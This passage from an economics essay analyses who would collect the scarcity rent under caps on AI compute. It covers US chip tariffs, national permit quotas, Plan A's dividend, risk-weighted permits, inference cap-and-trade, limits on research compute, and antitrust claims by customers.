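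Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter that ended in October (Taylor 2026, *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*). Customs statistics show $955 million in tariffs on this class of chips through early November. Taylor, a former Trump official and now a prominent critic, attributes $600 million to $820 million of that to Nvidia. The lower figure is 25% of the reported sales. He found no public account of how the government used the money.

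The sales are still only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter, and they may not last. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Washington has also tightened its controls since mid-November, including those on data centres in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely. Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left behind is worth about $100 billion a year. A 25% charge on that would raise $25 billion a year, so the United States has collected only a few per cent of what full access might bring.

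### When two governments must both agree

China has its own import licences. In August it began approving H200 imports case by case, and most of the chips that its companies may buy under American licences must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China probably isn't seeking revenue, because it wants its companies to use Chinese chips. But it could charge for import licences, since buyers need its approval.

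Suppose two governments must each approve the sale of a chip to a Chinese company, which would pay $12,000 more than the seller needs to receive. Either government could take most of this if the other charged nothing. If each demanded $7,000, the company wouldn't buy the chip and neither government would get anything. States that must all approve the same computing therefore need to agree on their combined charge.

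Governments can also take payment in other forms. In July 2026 the United States allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved Emirati companies to buy AI chips without individual licences. It linked this permission to Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure (Yu, 2026, *The AI Race Beyond Chips*). The Emiratis expect a return on their investment, but if they accept less than they could earn elsewhere, they are paying for access. That payment won't appear in any list of government receipts, so a compute treaty that required governments to report permit revenue could miss bargains like this.

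### Four countries and one hour of compute

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in the United States, a factory in Taiwan makes it, a data centre in Malaysia runs it, and a customer in Brazil uses it. In the long-run compute example, the customer pays $5 for an hour of compute that costs $2 to supply. Any of the four governments could collect the remaining $3 if the treaty gave it control of the scarce licence. Taiwan could sell rights to manufacture chips, the United States could sell rights to export them, Malaysia could sell rights to run them, and Brazil could sell rights to use them.

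The state that issues a permit has the first claim to the rent because nobody can use an hour of compute without its permission. Whether other states can take some of the rent depends on how easily companies can do without them. If permits were valid anywhere and Malaysia taxed data centres at $1 an hour, companies would move the work to Thailand or Indonesia. Taiwan could charge more, because few factories elsewhere can make the most advanced chips. If Taiwan added $1 an hour to the cost of chips, the value of a permit would fall from $3 to $2.

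The American tariff could have a similar effect. A 25% tariff on chips sent to one country would add about 38 cents to the $1.50 an hour that repays a chip's purchase. If the country could use its permits only at home, each would be worth about $2.62 instead of $3. A treaty that divided the permits but let members charge whatever they liked for exporting chips would not fully settle who gets the rent.

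A customer country would gain little if it were the only one to tax compute. If Brazil charged $1 an hour, its users would buy less, users elsewhere would buy the hours they gave up, and the world price would hardly fall. But if every customer country charged $1, the value of a permit would fall from $3 to $2, and their governments would collect a third of the rent.

Without such a tax, customers abroad would pay the scarcity rent to the exporting country, as American car buyers did in 1981. If the United States received permits in proportion to its 72% share of deployed compute, and half of the permitted compute hours served foreign customers, those customers would pay the United States about $65 billion a year in scarcity rent.

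### National quotas divide the money

A treaty that assigns each country a compute quota also assigns it a share of the rent. Whether a government auctions its permits or gives them to its companies only determines who within the country gets the money. With 60 billion permits at $3 each, every percentage point of the world quota is worth $1.8 billion a year.

| Rule for dividing quotas | United States | China | All other countries |
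|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | $130 billion | $18 billion | $32 billion |
| Population | $7 billion | $30 billion | $143 billion |
| Half by each rule | $69 billion | $24 billion | $87 billion |

These amounts assume that countries can sell permits to each other. Under the population rule, India would get more than 10 billion permits a year, worth over $30 billion. If it could not sell them abroad, most would be worth nothing until it had built enough data centres to use them. The United States would have permits for only about 2.5 billion hours and far more chips than they would cover. Its companies would want to move chips to India, and India could charge them to run the chips there.

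Security concerns may still lead governments to forbid trade in permits. The United States might accept a Chinese quota but refuse to let China buy more. In that case, the quotas determine both how much computing each country can do and how much rent it gets, and negotiators can't adjust one without changing the other. The proposal *AI 2040*, which splits compute between the United States and China, raises this problem.

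Negotiators could separate the right to use compute from the right to collect the rent by giving each country a fixed quota but charging it for the permits. If the United States kept its 72% share and paid $3 an hour, it would contribute $130 billion a year to a common fund, which members could divide by a different rule. For the rent to go to the whole world, the treaty itself would have to require such a payment, because a country that received its quota free could auction the permits and keep all the money.

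## Proposals for capping AI compute: who would be paid under each

The most detailed proposal for capping compute and paying people under the cap is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) arrives in 2040. The group calls the scenario's policies Plan A and recommends them, but does not expect governments to adopt them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

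Under Plan A, the American government would charge companies for permits to have chips and robots, and pay most of the money to American adults. Other proposals from 2026 would spend auction revenue on inspectors or give allowances away. Some would limit research without creating any permits.

### How Plan A would limit chips and robots

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal would begin. The two governments would order chip factories to ship only to licensed customers. They would also track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of these chips. Each country would still regulate its own companies, so no world authority would collect any money.

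By the early 2030s, robots and AI would be expanding the economy so fast that the participating countries would let production of robots and chips grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit would be 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Companies would want more of both, and a robot permit would cost about $200,000.

Rodriguez and Cox instead describe a limit of one doubling a year. The fourfold figure probably refers to the production of machines, and the doubling to the economy as a whole. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* puts economic growth in the scenario at 50% in 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox put it at about 85% by 2032–33.

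Five billion H100s would have more than a hundred times the world's computing power in late 2026, so this cap would slow growth without idling any working chips. Incumbents would therefore have little to be compensated for. Even if the government exempted every chip companies owned when the cap began, those chips would make up only a quarter of the total after one year of fourfold growth and a sixteenth after two.

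Plan A is a stock cap with paid permits, so it would be easier to verify than a use cap but would still raise revenue as a use cap would. Inspectors would only have to count chips to know what each company owed.

In Plan A, Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, which would raise the value of permits. In the compute example, a company whose secret method makes an hour of compute worth $12 keeps $7 of that. If every company knew the method and could earn $12 from an hour, they would bid the permit price up to $10, and the inventor's $7 would go to the government. People who think AI draws on common knowledge would welcome this, but Henry George would have objected because he wanted to tax only the value of unimproved land.

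### Can the permits pay for the dividend?

The "majority" of the permit fees would go to American adults, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. Each adult would get $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* describes these as yearly payments. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 2032 payments would total about $12 trillion.

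Whether robot permits could pay for it depends on whether companies pay the $200,000 for each robot every year or only once. If companies pay once, only the robots added in 2032 raise money that year, and their number depends on how fast the limit has grown.

| How companies pay | Robots that need a new payment in 2032 | Revenue at $200,000 each | Cost of the dividend as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
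| Every year | 80 million | $16 trillion | 76% |
| Once, and the number of robots grows fourfold a year | 60 million | $12 trillion | about 100% |
| Once, and the number of robots doubles each year | 40 million | $8 trillion | about 150% |

The price does not show whether the group means a yearly fee or a single payment. A yearly fee of $200,000 is about $23 an hour for a robot that never stops, and a single payment of the same amount spread over five years is less than $5 an hour. Either seems affordable for a machine that replaces a human worker. The difference would matter a great deal if governments later stopped adding robots. Yearly fees would keep coming in, but single payments would nearly stop, which would give Americans who lived on the dividend a strong reason to oppose any halt.

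The same figures give a rough range for the price of a chip permit. If $12 trillion is more than half of all the fees, the total is less than about $24 trillion. Robots would bring in $16 trillion a year, leaving at most about $8 trillion from chips, or roughly $1,700 a year (about 19 cents an hour) for computing power equal to one H100. The United States would also send about $4.8 trillion a year abroad. If permit fees had to cover those payments as well in 2032, chips would have to bring in at least $1 trillion, or about $190 a year for the same computing power.

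If companies pay every year, at least two-thirds of the money for Plan A's dividend would come from robots. The dividend is therefore a poor guide to how much a cap on compute alone could fund.

The later dividends are much harder to believe.

| | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to each American adult | $45,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Total cost for 270 million adults | $12 trillion | $270 trillion | $2,700 trillion |
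| Total cost compared with world output in 2023 | 11% | 2.5 times | 25 times |

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against overpriced companies, joked that the payments would arrive at about the same time as SpaceX became worth more than the world's yearly output. The group would reply that by then the economy would be doubling almost every year, and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37. A dividend would then have to replace wages as well as share out a rent, and income tax would fund little of it.

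Astral Codex Ten gives different figures, adjusted for a steep fall in prices: $25,000 in 2033, when the dividend begins, and $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend rises 64-fold in those two years, while the number of chips and robots could grow only 16-fold. The average machine would therefore have to contribute four times as much to the dividend, which implies that permits become much scarcer. Benzinga's figures rise only 22-fold in three years, while the number of machines could grow 64-fold. Each machine's contribution would fall by about two-thirds, which implies that permits become much more plentiful.

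Windfall Trust notes that critics dispute the scenario's assumptions about how much automated research would achieve and how quickly AI would spread through the economy. Less growth would mean less rent, but the idea could still work. If a robot permit cost $20,000 a year instead of $200,000, 80 million permits would bring in $1.6 trillion, or about $5,900 for each American adult, which is almost six times Alaska's 2026 dividend.

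A more serious problem is that the dividend would give voters a reason to want a looser cap. The group ties the dividend to the amount of compute, so people receive more as companies produce more chips. It chose compute because most other prices would be falling too fast to be a useful measure.

A plain share of permit revenue might do the opposite. In the compute example, if governments raised the cap from 60 billion hours to 70 billion, the permit price would fall from $3 to $2.25 and the yearly rent from $180 billion to about $158 billion. People who relied on that revenue would want the cap to stay where it was. But if demand were so strong that the price hardly fell, a looser cap would bring in more money under either rule.

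### Who is paid outside the United States

The state that issues the permits would collect the fees, as with import and export licences. American permit fees would go mainly to Americans, and Chinese fees would go to the Chinese government, which could share them with its people or keep them.

People in other countries would depend on the United States for payments. Benzinga reports that the American government would give about 4 billion adults abroad an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. It would exclude China because that country would be having "a similar AI wealth boom".

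This transfer would be huge by the standards of earlier proposals, at about 4.5% of the world's output in 2023, whereas Thomas Pogge asked for up to 1% of world income. But an American would get more than 37 times as much as someone in Malawi in 2032, and a hundred times as much by 2035. If the United States split the same $17 trillion equally among all of these adults, including Americans, each would get about $4,000.

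The group does not seem to think that Americans deserve more. In a comment on *Job-Less Utopia*, a post about a book on life after paid work, a reader cites the scenario's appendix, which reportedly explains that people outside the US get less only because an equal payment would be implausible. Like the argument for giving incumbents free permits, this one justifies giving Americans only as large a share as their voters would actually insist on.

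Astral Codex Ten describes a bargain in which other countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. It also calls their inclusion "a nice gesture", because no other country could do much with AI. Under the argument from exclusion, the United States would owe them the money, since the caps would bind them too.

Congress could also easily withdraw a dividend it paid to foreigners as a gesture. Alaska's legislators have repeatedly cut a dividend that goes to their own voters, and Congress would find it easier to cut one that went to people in other countries.

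A few countries might be able to demand more. Kokotajlo's group wants new data centres to be built where the rival power could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so that neither side would gain by racing ahead with the extra chips. The group calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. *Buying Into the Singularity* discusses why American data centres would end up in Mongolia, which borders China. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, however good the economics.

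Countries that agreed to become targets could reasonably ask for a share of the rent. If chip permits brought in $1 trillion a year and Mongolia got 1%, it would receive almost $2,900 a year for each of its 3.5 million people. A host's actual share would depend on how many other countries in the right places were willing to take the data centres for less.

### Splitting the caps between the United States and China

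There is no obvious rule for dividing robots and chips between the United States and China. China has more robots, so the United States would reject limits based on how many each country already has. Limits based on population would reduce China's lead but still leave it well ahead. At the American rate of 80 million robots for about 345 million people, China would be allowed around 330 million.

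The positions are reversed for chips because the United States has far more of them than China. The United States would prefer an allocation based on existing shares, and China would prefer one based on population.

Letting both countries increase their compute fourfold a year would not avoid this argument, because it would preserve their starting ratio, which is grandfathering for states. Both governments would also have a reason to build as many machines as possible before the talks ended.

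Each country's share of the compute quota affects its security as well as its income. According to a calculation in Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow nine times as much as China's over ten years. So neither country could safely accept a smaller quota in return for cash.

One possible compromise is a swap in which the United States keeps its lead in chips and China keeps its lead in robots. Plan A's figures imply that, for the United States, robot permits would be worth at least twice as much in total as chip permits when companies pay yearly. If the same ratio held under the swap, China would come out ahead financially. American negotiators might still prefer the chips, because chips matter more for leadership in AI.

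The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. With permits costing $200,000, manufacturers would work hard to design machines that fell just outside the definition, as Icelanders did with small boats.

### Permits weighted by risk

In February 2026 Christoph proposed auctioning risk-weighted permits and using the money to build up auditing and safety work in countries that lack it. An hour of more dangerous computing would use up more permits, just as more damaging CFCs count for more under the Montreal Protocol.

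If an hour of training a frontier model took two permits and an hour of answering customers' questions took one (these weights are invented), then at $3 a permit the trainer would pay $6 and the company serving customers would pay $3. Charging more for the more dangerous work partly answers the objection that the rent has little to do with the size of the danger. But total payments would still rise and fall with demand.

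Someone would also have to set the weights. Raising a job's weight from one to two would cost its owner $3 an hour, so companies would lobby over the weights as hard as they would over free permits.

Paying for inspectors first makes sense because a cap that nobody can check would soon stop creating a rent. But if 150 countries each got $20 million a year for inspectors, the total would be only $3 billion, less than 2% of the $180 billion rent in the compute example. Safety research could use much more, though countries with few researchers in the field would struggle to spend most of $180 billion well. A large worldwide auction would therefore leave most of the money unallocated, and the argument over whether to divide it equally or by need would start again.

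Like the Multilateral Fund, Christoph's plan would pay for compliance and leave the argument from exclusion unanswered.

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would instead cap inference, the computing a trained model does to answer its users. They want to make AI more efficient and more widely accessible. They would give companies all the allowances free because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay.

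The free shares would be unequal. Bornstein and Bedi think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, no more than a newer, smaller company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI would probably have to turn users away.

An allowance is in effect a budget of energy, and the amount of computing a company can do with it depends on the company's efficiency:

F = A ÷ E

Here F is the number of operations the company may run, A is the energy its allowances cover, and E is the energy it uses for each operation. Suppose two companies each get allowances for a trillion joules. One uses 1 joule for every trillion operations and the other uses 2. The first can run a trillion trillion operations and the second half as many. If both have the same number of customers, the first will have allowances left over to sell.

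Efficient companies would gain. So would companies that already have many users, since they would get most of the allowances. Newcomers would have to buy allowances from them, as newcomers to Iceland's fisheries have to buy quota. Users would gain little, because companies would still charge them for the value of allowances they got free, as European power companies did.

How often the regulator updated the shares would also matter. Bornstein and Bedi mention as a model the European Union's practice of adjusting free allowances to a two-year average of each company's output, and they would measure an AI company's output by the operations it runs. In the compute example, suppose a company got one free permit next year for each hour it used this year. Anyone who sold a permit would also lose the free permit that would have followed in each later year, so nobody would sell for $3. At a 5% return,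 the price would be about $63, which is $3 for this year plus $60 for the permanent right to $3 a year. Companies would treat such permits as permanent property even if the law described them as lasting one year.

As with carbon leakage, companies can avoid the cap by moving abroad only if some countries stay outside it. Free allowances discourage this only if a company loses them by leaving.

The plan would also do little to slow AI. It caps energy use, so if chips became twice as efficient, companies could run twice as many operations with the same allowances. The cap also covers only inference, so it would not limit training.

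### Limits on research when nothing is sold

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean, two of the six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's scenario, proposed a simpler plan for compute reallocation. It would limit the computing that each AI company uses to make its models more capable, and let the company use its other chips to serve customers or for other permitted work. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar rule for the United States, which China could later match. Under that rule, 80% of compute would go to serving customers and 20% to research and development.

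More than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Kokotajlo's rule would have allowed less than $1.8 billion for that, so at least $2.7 billion worth of computing would have moved to customers in those six months.

If governments give each company a fixed number of research hours, nobody buys a permit, but the hours are still scarce and the companies keep the rent. In the version of the compute example where the cap covers only training and research and other customers pay $1.20 an hour, that rent would be $228 billion a year, the same as the value of the permits.

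The rent would raise companies' profits or reduce their losses. The result is the same as giving incumbents all the permits for free, except that they can't trade. A company with a very valuable project can't buy hours from a company with a less valuable one, so some of the better research doesn't get done.

A percentage limit works differently, because a company can get more research time by buying more chips. Under the 80/20 rule, a company that wants one more hour of research must add five hours of computing and use four of them to serve customers. At $2 an hour, the five hours cost $10. If customers pay $1.20 an hour for their four, the company gets back $4.80, so the extra hour of research costs it $5.20 instead of $2. The extra $3.20 goes to customers, who get four hours at 80 cents an hour below cost.

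Under a percentage rule, customers would receive part of the rent as cheap service. But if they were willing to pay the full $2, the rule would add nothing to the cost of research. A company could expand its research as fast as it found new customers, so total research could keep growing. A percentage limit is therefore easier for companies to accept than a fixed number of hours, but less reliable for slowing AI.

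Governments could collect some of the rent without creating permits by charging for each hour of research. The job records that Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check would show how much each company owed. The limit itself would already give companies a reason to label research as customer service, and the charge would add another.

### What customers could claim

AI companies could also agree on limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such an agreement would raise no public money, and the companies would keep any rent it created.

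Chatbot subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

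The subscribers argue that rivals who agree to hold back a product harm the people who buy it. Under American antitrust law, customers who bought directly from the companies can recover three times what an illegal agreement cost them. If an agreement kept a $20 monthly subscription $2 above its competitive price, each subscriber would lose $24 a year and could recover $72.

Subscribers would have difficulty proving a loss, because a slowdown in research mainly delays better models, and it is hard to put a price on a model that doesn't exist yet. If companies moved chips from research to customers, subscribers might even get faster answers or higher usage limits in the meantime. Subscribers would also have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public statements by several executives that they would like to slow down are not an agreement.

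A court could treat an agreement to hold back AI research as harmful to customers even if prices stayed the same. This theory has some precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. AI companies might argue that they were trying to prevent a disaster, but American courts have usually been reluctant to let competitors decide that competition is too dangerous.

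An antitrust exemption would let the companies keep the rent and take away customers' best legal argument for recovering it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

If Congress imposed the limit instead, customers would generally have no antitrust claim, because the companies would be obeying the law. The customers' payments would then be scarcity rent rather than cartel profit, though customers could still ask Congress for a share of it.

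Heavy users would have the largest claims for compensation. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription goes entirely to chip time at $2 an hour, which buys ten hours. At $5 an hour under a cap on all computing, the same ten hours would cost $50, or $360 more a year, while an equal worldwide dividend would return only $22. Refunding users in proportion to their losses would be fairer to this subscriber, but it would send most of the money to large businesses in rich countries.
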